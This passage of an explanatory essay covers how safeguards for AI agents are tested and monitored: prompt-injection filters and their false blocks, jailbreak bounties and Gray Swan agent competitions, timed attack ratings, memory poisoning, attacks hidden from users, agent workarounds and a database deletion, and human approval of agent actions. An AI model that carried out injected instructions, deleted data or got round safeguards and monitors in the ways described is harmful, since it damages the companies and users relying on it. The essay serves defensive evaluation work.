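Many evaluations, such as Gray Swan's with its 1,804 attacks, consist only of attacks, so they don't measure how often a safeguard blocks legitimate requests. Nasr and colleagues did measure how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. PIGuard resisted the adaptive search better than any other defence in the table, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. The two results may have the same cause, because a filter that blocks a lot of everything will also block many attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest resistance if developers adjusted them to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

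Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off. DeAction, a guard that compares each proposed action with the user's request, was among the few defences that reduced attacks on the fixed pages, but it also raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages for one of the agents. The researchers then retrained another filter on their own malicious pages. It stopped every attack, but it flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one agent and 77% for the other, compared with 1% before retraining. Its perfect score came from the fixed pages, so it might still fail against an attacker who adapted to it.

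A tester can measure false blocks during a penetration test with little extra work. For the database check, the tester could replay a few thousand legitimate commands from the company's logs before and after each repair and count how many the check blocks.

### What a successful attack proves, and what it leaves out

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, so the test needs no large sample or control group. Anyone with the same access can repeat the attack, and it usually shows the company what to repair. A good report also records how much work the attack took. According to NIST, penetration tests can also show how much skill an attacker needs and whether the company's staff notice the attack and respond well. A clinical trial would rarely produce either result.

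A penetration test doesn't reveal how many flaws remain, but testers can estimate the number with a method biologists use to count fish. If one tester finds 12 flaws, another working separately finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16 different flaws, so an estimated 4 remain. This method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice, testers with similar training are likely to miss the flaws that worry a company most and tend to find the same easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

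*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. For example, an outsider might plant something in an agent's long-term memory that affects its behaviour weeks later. Most test environments reset the agent after every attempt, so a tester using one would never see this. A penetration tester could look for it, but only if the schedule allowed for weeks of waiting.

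A penetration test also doesn't show how often harm will occur. Suppose a tester's complaint form makes the agent leak the customer table in 30% of attempts. If the company receives one such form a year, it should expect 0.3 leaks a year. If it receives a hundred, it should expect 30, or at least a first leak within days. The test provides the 30% but not the number of forms, which depends on how many attackers there are and what other targets they have.

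A penetration test is even less informative about accidents, though some repairs prevent both attacks and accidents. Taking away the agent's permission to delete stops both malicious and mistaken deletions. But if the company only installs a better filter for complaint forms, the agent can still confuse the live table with the test copy as often as before.

### Whether the attackers are realistic

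One objection is that nearly any safeguard will fail against an attacker with unlimited time, so a company learns little from such a test about the attackers it will actually meet. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources and said they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their search also had access to information that a real outsider might lack, including the filters' confidence scores. People in the competition could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which someone who submits a complaint form normally couldn't do. Anthropic says of its own adaptive tests that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that each failed attempt increases the chance that someone will notice them.

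The objection is right about access but weaker about effort. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence. Zhang and colleagues allowed only ten rounds. Both are small numbers for an automated attacker. An attacker can also avoid making suspicious failed attempts on the real target by practising elsewhere, for example by buying the same product and attacking a private copy. Zhang and colleagues took pages that had succeeded against one agent and tried them unchanged on agents using two other models with the same defences. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%.

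Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in the way that good encryption does if someone can break it with a day's work on ordinary computers. This standard seems right if the developer claims that attacks are impossible. It is too strict for a company choosing between two imperfect checks, one that takes an hour to break and one that takes a month.

Safe makers dealt with this problem by measuring the effort needed to break in. Nobody expects a safe to resist a burglar indefinitely, so ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) sorts safes into classes such as TL-15, for safes that must withstand an attack with tools for 15 minutes. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, the clock runs only while the tools are touching the safe, so a real burglary would take much longer.

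A rating can also vary with the type of attack. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, lists Class 5 cabinets for government documents as resistant to 20 man-hours of surreptitious entry, 30 man-minutes of covert entry and 10 man-minutes of forced entry. Forcing a cabinet open could take only minutes but would leave obvious damage, while getting in without leaving a trace takes far longer. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Timed Evaluation of Forced-Entry-Resistant Systems* (2021) adds that the result of a timed attack depends on the tools, the number of attackers and the sophistication of the attack.

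A developer could rate the database check in a similar way. The developer might report that two experienced testers, who knew the check's design and could submit forms but not see the agent's reasoning, needed 30 hours and 2,000 forms to cause a first deletion. The developer would separately rate how hard it is to copy the customer table, which the check may do much less to prevent. The company could then ask whether its staff would notice 2,000 strange complaints.

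To calculate such a rating properly, the developer has to include failed attacks. With Spotlighting protecting GPT-5 Mini, the search never succeeded in 53% of scenarios. In the others, the median number of queries to a first success was 73.5, not much higher than the 58 with no defence. If the failures count as taking more than 800 queries, the median for all scenarios is above 800. Statisticians in drug trials do the same for patients still alive at the end of a study, recording that they survived at least that long. On this measure, Spotlighting made a real difference to GPT-5 Mini, even though it did almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search varied a good deal from run to run, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

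A rating is less durable for software than for a safe. A burglar who has opened one safe still needs most of the 15 minutes to open the next, but an attacker can reuse a working complaint form in seconds. A rating for an agent safeguard should therefore report separately the effort needed to find the first working attack and the effort needed to repeat it. Software attackers' tools also improve faster than drills and crowbars. The search in Nasr and colleagues' study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write its attacks, and a newer model might need fewer queries. A developer could keep the rating current by repeating the search with each new generation of models and publishing the date with the result.

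## Bug bounties and public attack competitions

A penetration test depends on the few people a company hires and ends with their contract. A bug bounty is open to many more people and often has no end date, but the company can't control how hard anyone looks. Netscape pioneered bug bounties in 1995, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023). Google, Apple and the US Department of Defense now run their own, and platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd connect smaller companies with researchers.

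### From offer to payment

The company first publishes a scope, which lists the products people may attack and the flaws it will pay for. For the customer database, it might pay for any complaint form that makes the agent delete or copy a table in a practice version of the system. Flaws outside the scope earn nothing, however serious, so few people will look for them.

The rules usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or report anyone who follows them. It serves the same purpose as a penetration tester's written permission, but covers people the company hasn't hired. A company can only make this promise on its own behalf. If the practice agent can reach another company's payment service, the finder still has no right to attack that service.

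Bug bounty payments depend on the severity of the flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) says that Google publishes a table of maximum rewards and adjusts each payment for how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how good the report is. Google's engineers check every report, and most contain no flaw that needs a repair. Others describe a flaw that someone has already reported, and programmes usually pay only the first finder. AI has added to this work. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after receiving many AI-generated reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

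The last step is disclosure. The finder normally agrees to give the company time to repair the flaw before publishing the details. If the company does nothing, the threat of publication pressures it to act.

### Who finds flaws, and how soon

Bounties tend to bring in many reports at first. OpenAI's first programme uncovered 14 flaws within 24 hours of its launch in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discoveries fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that formula, the tenth week brings about 40% as many discoveries as the first, and the fifty-second about 20%.

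The decline occurs partly because the easy flaws run out and partly because researchers leave. HackerOne launched a new public programme about every two months, and researchers moved to the new ones, where flaws were easier to find. Flaws found later earned larger bounties on average, but not enough to make up for the extra difficulty. Few reports in a programme's second year may therefore mean that the software has improved or that the best researchers have gone elsewhere.

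Maillart and colleagues also found that each researcher could expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, while the total number found grew faster than the number of researchers. They think this is because people bring different skills and try different things. If so, a company would gain more from attracting new researchers than from keeping the same ones for longer.

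Higher rewards can attract productive researchers. In July 2024, Google raised its top rewards by up to 200%, and over the next six months it received about 13 more confirmed flaws a month, an increase of 37%. Wang and colleagues caution that the evidence that higher rewards caused the overall increase is not definitive, but they found a clearer increase in high-value flaws. Experienced researchers who switched to more valuable targets reported some of these, and a small number of very productive newcomers reported others. Many of these flaws had probably existed before July but had not been reported.

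### Bounties for AI safeguards

AI developers have used the same methods to test both whether a model gives forbidden answers and whether an agent takes forbidden actions.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) is about safeguarding a model's answers. The classifiers are AI filters that block dangerous questions and replies, in this case mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic ran a two-month bounty on a prototype, then a week-long public challenge on an improved version. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique for getting detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions.

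Gray Swan's public competitions mostly concern the actions AI systems take. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first large competition for agents, which used 22 models and 44 scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which the attack also had to stay hidden from the user.

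| Event | Participants | Effort | Successes | Payment | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic bounty | 183 | over 3,000 hours | no universal jailbreak | up to $15,000 offered | answers |
| Anthropic challenge, February 2025 | 339 | over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | 4 people passed all 8 questions, 1 with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 | answers |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 | $171,800 | mostly actions, with simulated tools |
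| Gray Swan, late 2025 | 464 | 272,000 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 | actions |

Anthropic's two results are compatible. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one per 1,000 hours. The challenge produced one in 3,700 hours. At that rate, a 3,000-hour bounty would find nothing 44% of the time. This calculation generously assumes that every hour is equally likely to produce a jailbreak. The two systems also differed. The prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, which may also have made it harder to break. In the challenge, an automatic grader gave participants immediate feedback on whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

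A universal jailbreak is also the wrong standard for testing safeguards against irreversible actions. All 339 people in Anthropic's count passed the first question, but only four passed the eighth. Anthropic reasonably required all eight because someone trying to make a weapon would need many answers. But an attacker who wants to delete a database needs only one command, so the equivalent of passing the first question would be enough.

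However, actions are easier to judge than answers. Anthropic's grader had to assess whether an answer was detailed enough to be dangerous, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, a program could check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, although an AI judge still had to assess whether the agent's reply concealed it.

Attackers manipulated every model in both Gray Swan competitions. In the first, every model failed in every type of scenario, and attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. In the later one, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe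 the rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-step attack, not as the frequency of attacks in real use.

Both competitions mainly tested the models' own resistance. A company that puts an approval step or a permission limit around the same model would need to test the combination. Gray Swan's October 2026 competition came closer to this by targeting what the *Beam Model Technical Report* calls "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. It offered $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. It tested actions in simulated environments, and the rules required a person to direct each agent. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but the company's chief executive,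 Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up such attacks now takes much more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it.

OpenAI's security bounty pays for ordinary software flaws in its products, so it doesn't test the models' answers or actions. The top reward had risen from $20,000 to $100,000, as SecurityWeek reported. In November 2026, OpenAI raised most of the lower rewards, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $172,000 with them. Software flaws can still matter for an agent, because an attacker who takes over the server that runs a safeguard doesn't need to fool the model.

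OpenAI (2026) opened a separate safety bounty in March for flaws in the behaviour of its AI. According to the journalist Quinn, it pays up to $7,500 for flaws in agent products, which is less than a thirteenth of the top security reward before bonuses.

### What it means when nobody reports anything

Suppose a company offers a bounty for flaws in its database check and receives no reports for six months. The check may be strong, but the reward may also have been too low to interest anyone, or the scope may have left out the weak point. Someone may also have found a flaw and sold it to someone else.

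A simple comparison shows when a finder has a financial reason to report. Let B be the bounty and q the chance that the company pays it, allowing for rejected reports and people who got there first. Let V be the value of selling or using the flaw, p the chance of getting caught and L the loss if that happens. Reporting pays better when

q × B > V − p × L

OpenAI pays at most $7,500 for safety flaws in agents. If the finder of a flaw has a 60% chance of receiving that amount, reporting it is worth $4,500 on average. If a criminal would pay $20,000 for the flaw, and the finder has a 2% chance of losing $200,000 by getting caught, selling it is worth $16,000. A $30,000 bounty would make reporting worth $18,000, which is more than selling. Reporting would also be worth more at the original $7,500 if the chance of getting caught rose to 10%, because the expected loss would cancel out the proceeds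 of the sale. All of these numbers except the $7,500 are invented, but the example shows that a company can encourage reports by paying more, paying more reliably or making crime riskier. Maillart and colleagues similarly recommend making payment more certain so that fewer people turn to the black market.

Most security researchers would not sell to a criminal at any price, but they still have to decide whether to search at all. A search that takes 60 hours, worth $100 each, costs $6,000. If it has a 50% chance of success, an honest researcher can expect to earn half of $4,500, or $2,250, with the $7,500 bounty and won't search, while a dishonest one can expect half of $16,000, or $8,000, and will. In this example, the low bounty leaves only criminals with a financial reason to look, and they won't tell the company what they find. The honest researcher would start looking once the bounty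 passed $20,000.

Some people look for vulnerabilities out of curiosity, for practice or to build a reputation, as well as for money, which may explain why 464 people competed for $40,000. But a company shouldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence of security unless it has reason to think that capable people were looking.

Anthropic's empty bounty is more informative than most because the company reported how many people took part and for roughly how long. A company without such figures could plant a known flaw in the practice system, as it might to test a hired expert. If nobody reports that flaw in six months, the lack of other reports is very weak evidence that the system has no other flaws. The planted flaw should be about as hard to find as the ones the company fears, though this match is difficult to judge in advance.

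A bounty's scope can also leave out the main danger. A bounty for malicious complaint forms would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with no attacker present. Bounties could cover workarounds if they paid people to find ordinary tasks in which an agent gets around a restriction. But they are a poor way to measure how often accidents happen, because someone who runs a thousand tasks without seeing a mistake has no reason to report that.

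### Why the number of flaws is a poor measure of risk

The number of flaws reported can overstate a company's risk, because attackers exploit few of them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than 100,000 software flaws for the year by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers are known to have exploited only about 1.4% of the flaws, or roughly one in seventy.

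The low percentage is only partly reassuring. If the percentage stayed the same while the total number of flaws doubled, the number of exploited flaws doubled too. The percentage also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. An average over all software may not apply to an agent with access to money, since attackers choose flaws that are easy to use against valuable targets. The company needs to know how much access, skill and equipment an attacker would need to exploit each flaw, and what the attacker could do with it.

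Another problem with counting successful attacks on AI models is that many are copies. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates from their 8,648 successes. In the curated set they later analysed, one group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one person, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Someone could count the group as 63 flaws or as one.

This may also explain why returns didn't fall in that competition, where the number of successes against each model rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts. The models stayed the same, so participants could reuse a successful technique in the next scenario, whereas in an ordinary bounty the company repairs a flaw and won't pay for it twice. Prize rules also affect the count. Gray Swan's first competition rewarded the number of successes, among other things, while Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the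 shortest successful prompt in each of their challenges.

A larger collection of attacks can even be less useful than a smaller one. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 successful attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. A gap that size in 40 tasks could be luck, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers think the more productive tool kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned to resist those and little else.

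### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

A bug report reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. Some of the others may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed some that the ledger doesn't show, so the true share is probably higher. But many of these projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't read reports as fast as an AI can write them.

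The delay matters because more people know about a flaw once it has been reported. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for handling such flaws, in which the maintainers decide who learns of them first. Better reports also help. OpenAI's new bounty pays extra for a reliable demonstration of a flaw, because the demonstration shows engineers when an attacker could use the flaw and what to change.

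For the database check, a company could publish how long it took to fix each reported flaw and how many remain unfixed. If a flaw is serious, the company could also turn off the agent's ability to delete records until it fixes the flaw. Few owners of ordinary software can disable a feature so easily, but the company can because its employees can still delete records by hand.

### What counts as a repair in a trained model

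Flaws in a trained model's behaviour are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software, because there is no faulty line of code that a programmer can change and then test. OpenAI's first bug bounty excluded problems with its models' behaviour because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. OpenAI now pays for reports of some of these problems, but they are still hard to fix.

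One possible repair is to retrain the model on the reported attack, but this may teach it to recognise only that wording, as seems to have happened in the experiment with the two tools. The same researchers got better results by rewarding their attack tool for finding new techniques, then training the model to check that each action served the user's request. Zorz reports that even after this training, persistent attackers broke into up to 10% of the 40 tasks. The retrained version of one model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so it had not simply learned to refuse.

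Another fix is to update a filter outside the model. Anthropic says it can quickly adapt its classifiers to a new attack and watch for users who repeatedly trigger them. It deliberately did neither during its public challenge, so the result doesn't show how well the classifiers would resist attacks with those defenses in place. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company's continuing bounty also tests whether its monitoring detects the attacks.

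Both repairs need a more demanding retest than a fix to ordinary software does, because attacks on models don't work every time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same model, many failed, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half still worked. If an attack works half the time and the repair did nothing, the attack still has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest, but only a 3% chance of failing in five independent retests. Any variations in the retest should be ones the company kept out of the training.

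The most dependable repair may be one made outside the model. Removing the agent's permission to delete doesn't make the model harder to fool, but the repair still works after the next model upgrade. A company that relied on retraining would have to retest every old attack on the new model.

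## Monitoring after deployment

However a company repairs its database check, it will learn whether the repair works mainly by monitoring the agent in use. Security teams and drug regulators both monitor after release, but security teams look for attackers, while drug regulators look for harm in a population. An agent needs both kinds of monitoring because outsiders may attack it and it also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it.

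### From logs to new rules, and from reports to new labels

Threat monitoring starts with logs. For the customer database, the company would record every command, the account that issued it and the text the agent had just read. The Frontier Model Forum describes the harness, which connects a model to its tools, as a natural place for logging because the agent's actions pass through it. The company would also want the database host's own log, which the agent can't edit and which would show a deletion that bypassed the harness.

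A detection program then compares the logs with a set of rules. One rule might flag any command that copies more than 1,000 customer records to an unfamiliar address. A match produces an alert, which an analyst triages by deciding whether it is genuine and how urgent it is. If someone really is copying the table, the company suspends the agent's credentials and looks for the complaint form that started it. The analyst then writes a new rule for similar forms and runs it over the old logs to check whether the same trick worked earlier.

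Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when harm is rare. Anthropic found that Claude Code's auto mode blocked 0.4% of real commands and 83% of overeager ones. If a detector with those rates checked 10,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, it would flag about 8 harmful commands and 40 legitimate ones, so five alerts in six would be false. An analyst who sees that ratio every day may become as careless as an employee who has forty requests to approve.

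Post-market surveillance of drugs starts with reports of adverse reactions. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about all serious and unexpected reactions, and clinicians and patients may report them voluntarily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness*. Reviewers search the reports for a signal, meaning a reaction that turns up more often than expected with one drug. They seldom know exactly how many people took the drug, so they often compare its reports with those about other drugs. If liver failure appears in 25 of 500 reports about a new drug (5%) and 1,000 of 100,000 reports about other drugs (1%), the ratio is 5.

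A ratio of 5 is a reason to investigate, but a newspaper story about the drug could have prompted the extra reports. Investigators read the individual cases and look for other causes. They may also compare the health records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who didn't. If the evidence is strong enough, the company adds a warning to the label, or the drug comes off the market.

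Security analysts can often act on a single event, because they can see in the log which command copied a database table, for example. Drug reviewers usually need many events, because some patients would have had liver failure even without the drug. An analyst may also have only minutes to stop an attack, while a drug investigation can take months. A drug warning protects more patients as more doctors read it, but attackers can learn from a published detection rule what to avoid.

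The drug method is often more useful for an agent's accidents. A company can learn very little from one overwritten address. But if employees had to restore records from backup twice in every 100,000 tasks before a model update and six times afterwards, the company would have reason to investigate, even if no single command had triggered an alert.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that monitoring designed for human-initiated actions may not be enough for agents that run long jobs with several sub-agents. A rule that flags 500 commands at three in the morning makes sense for an office worker, but a busy agent might run that many every night. Separate rules are probably needed to detect agents trying to get around safeguards. For example, a company could flag any new credential or unfamiliar route that an agent uses in the ten minutes after a safeguard blocks it.

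### Security controls on paper and in the field

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) looked for a ranking of safeguards by how well they reduce harm. It found much less agreement than one might expect, given that companies have monitored ordinary computer systems for decades.

A desk study of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic security measures that companies need for certain public contracts, had reassuring results. The researchers invented four companies and drew 200 software flaws at random from a list of ten thousand. They judged that 137 of the flaws could affect the companies, and that the scheme's measures would wholly or partly mitigate 135 of those (98.5%).

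Woods and Seymour expect the real figure to be well below 98.5%. The study assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't. It also chose flaws at random, whereas attackers exploit only about 5% of flaws and choose the ones that give them the most access for the least effort. An attacker who knew about the two flaws that Cyber Essentials didn't cover would use one of them.

Field studies avoid these assumptions by following organisations that face real attackers. Woods and Seymour collected 18 such studies, 11 from industry and 7 from academic researchers, with outcomes that included infected devices, ransomware and insurance claims. A study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, cut the risk of compromise by 99%. A study of Google accounts found that prompts on a user's device stopped 94%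 of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted ones.

The insurance broker Marsh instead compared companies' answers to a questionnaire with their insurance claims. Of the eleven controls it tested, multi-factor login had the smallest effect. The table lists six of the controls.

| Control | How many times less likely a claim was |
|---|---|
| Hardening (closing off features an attacker could use) | 5.58 |
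| Privileged access management (limits on administrators' accounts) | 2.92 |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 |
| Security training | 1.76 |
| Email filtering | 1.56 |
| Multi-factor login | 1.44 |

On this reading, companies with multi-factor login had about 31% fewer claims, and companies that used hardening had about 82% fewer.

The gap between 99% and 31% may arise partly because one study measured accounts and the other measured companies. If a company has 1,000 accounts and the login rule covers 95% of them, 50 remain unprotected, and an attacker needs only one. Woods and Seymour suspect that such uneven roll-out explains part of the gap. A login rule also doesn't protect a badly configured server that an attacker can enter without logging in, which is the sort of weakness that hardening fixes.

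Marsh's clients may also face better attackers than the average Microsoft user does. Some criminals take over a victim's phone number to receive the login codes, but few would go to that trouble for an ordinary email account.

The ranking may also be partly wrong. Marsh tested one control at a time, so each figure partly reflects whatever else those companies did differently. In another study in the review, companies with multi-factor login paid the ransom in 69% of ransomware cases, compared with 81% for companies without it. Multi-factor login doesn't help anyone recover files, so the more careful companies probably had both multi-factor login and a good recovery plan. Carefulness would make multi-factor login look better than it is, so it can't explain the low figure of 1.44. It might explain some of the 5.58 for hardening, if only unusually careful companies say that they harden their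 systems.

None of the 18 studies randomly assigned a control, so none can establish what caused the results. Most compared companies that had a control with companies that didn't. Woods and Seymour still think correlations are useful when several studies agree and there is a good technical reason for the result, so they put more trust in hardening and fast updates. That seems a fair way to decide which measures to adopt first, but a company shouldn't expect hardening to cut its own claims by 82%.

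They also conclude that how a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one, so comparing companies with and without an approval step for agents could be misleading. The comparison would be even harder to make from outside. Insurers can scan a company's web and mail servers over the internet, but they can't see who approves an agent's commands, so they would have to rely on questionnaires or on logs that the company agrees to share.

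### When a good control looks harmful

Attackers prefer some victims to others, and the victims they prefer tend to buy more protection. As a result, simple statistics can link more security spending, or more frequent updates, to more break-ins, as Woods and Böhme (2021) found in *SoK*. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a control that halves break-ins at both banks and bakeries.

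| | With the control | Broken into | Without the control | Broken into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 900 | 180 (20%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Bakeries | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 36 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 182 (18.2%) | 1,000 | 76 (7.6%) |

Most companies with the control are banks, which attackers target far more often, so someone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the control more than doubles the risk. Woods and Böhme report that security does explain differences in break-ins when researchers account for the level of threat and how exposed each company is.

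Timing causes a similar error. A company that suffers a break-in often buys protection the following month, so a survey at the end of the year records both. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for both problems with a compulsory government survey of Israeli companies. The survey asked companies which of 20 precautions they took and whether they had handled an attack in the past 12 months. Even after the researchers adjusted for size, industry and other features that attract attackers, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point higher chance of an incident.

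To deal with the timing, Gandal and colleagues used a cybersecurity directive that the Israeli government issued in June 2017, well before the attacks in the survey. They studied 993 companies that knew of the directive, 384 of which said they had fully implemented it. Their method, instrumental variables, requires something that changes how many precautions companies take and affects attacks only through those precautions.

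Companies that had implemented the directive were 15.4 percentage points more likely to take all six basic precautions, such as encrypting files and keeping software up to date. The published estimates imply that these companies were about 5.8 points less likely to have an incident. If the precautions explain that whole difference, taking all six lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8/15.4, or about 38 percentage points. For the companies at highest risk, the chance would fall from 80% to 42%.

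The change of direction is more convincing than the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 81-point reduction to a 5-point increase, and the p-value is 0.09. The method also assumes that companies which followed the directive differed from the others only in their precautions. Gandal and colleagues treat compliance as a sign of vigilance, but vigilant managers may also hire better staff or react faster, which would exaggerate the benefit of the six measures. Gandal and colleagues note that some companies may have complied because of an attack, which would understate it. The survey also counted failed attacks as incidents, and only about a tenth of the companies with an incident reported any harm.

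Agent safeguards will probably produce the same illusion. A sensible company puts its strictest check on the agent that can delete the customer table and none on the agent that drafts newsletters. If someone later compares the two, the agent with the check will have lost more data. To correct for this, researchers would need to know what each agent had permission to do and when the company added each safeguard. Companies could easily log both at the time, but nobody can reliably reconstruct them years later.

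### How people approve what agents do

The largest published records of agent safeguards in use come from Anthropic and OpenAI. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts asking them to approve an action. By August the figure had risen to 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work.

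A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, though. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent Codex approves 99.1% of requests, and that it stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands is better evidence against human approval, because the researchers knew which requests were dangerous.

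In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off. If surveyed, these users' employers would probably still say their agents had an approval step, much as Marsh's clients said they used multi-factor login.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may work for a coding mistake that the user can undo, but it is a poor way to prevent a deletion,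 which may be over before anyone interrupts. People also interrupted mostly for reasons other than preventing damage, such as to supply missing technical information or because the agent was slow.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions and privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying data by hand. Anthropic also can't see what its customers do with an action after the model proposes it, so some of the actions may have been simulated or sent to a human reviewer.

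### The missing denominator and the undetected miss

OpenAI's account of its own staff's use of Codex shows how little can be learned from ordinary records about what a safeguard misses. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where the automatic reviewer doesn't check them. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

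A miss rate is the number of harmful actions that got through, divided by the number of harmful actions the agent attempted. The OpenAI sample provides neither number. Any number of the 7 denials may have been correct, and nobody knows how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful. The false blocks are also uncertain, because OpenAI measured the 99.1% on actions that users had approved, and the remaining 0.9% were mistakes only if the users were right to approve them.

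Customer stories have the same gap. Anthropic cites Gusto, where about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a denial, as evidence that auto mode is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But the rate would be the same if every denial had been a mistake.

A company that reviews only blocked commands can't tell how many harmful ones got through. For example, an automatic check might examine 10,000 database commands in a month and block 30, of which employees judge 10 to be harmful. If those were the only harmful commands that month, the check missed none, but if another 10 got through, it missed half.

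To estimate how many harmful commands the check missed, the company could have an expert read a random 500 of the 9,970 it allowed. If none is harmful, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.6% on the share of allowed commands that are harmful. But 0.6% of 9,970 is about 60 commands, so with the 10 harmful commands it caught, the check could still have missed 60 out of 70, or 86%. The company would do better to review every allowed command that could change or copy many records at once. If there were 300 of those and the expert found two harmful ones, the miss rate would be 2 in 12, or about 17%, provided the other 9,670 allowed commands were harmless.

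Even careful human review finds only the harm that people can recognise. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample also left out every harmful action that nobody noticed, which is a larger problem. If there were another 52 of those, and the check would have missed half of them because they were also hard for software to detect, the true miss rate would be about 34%.

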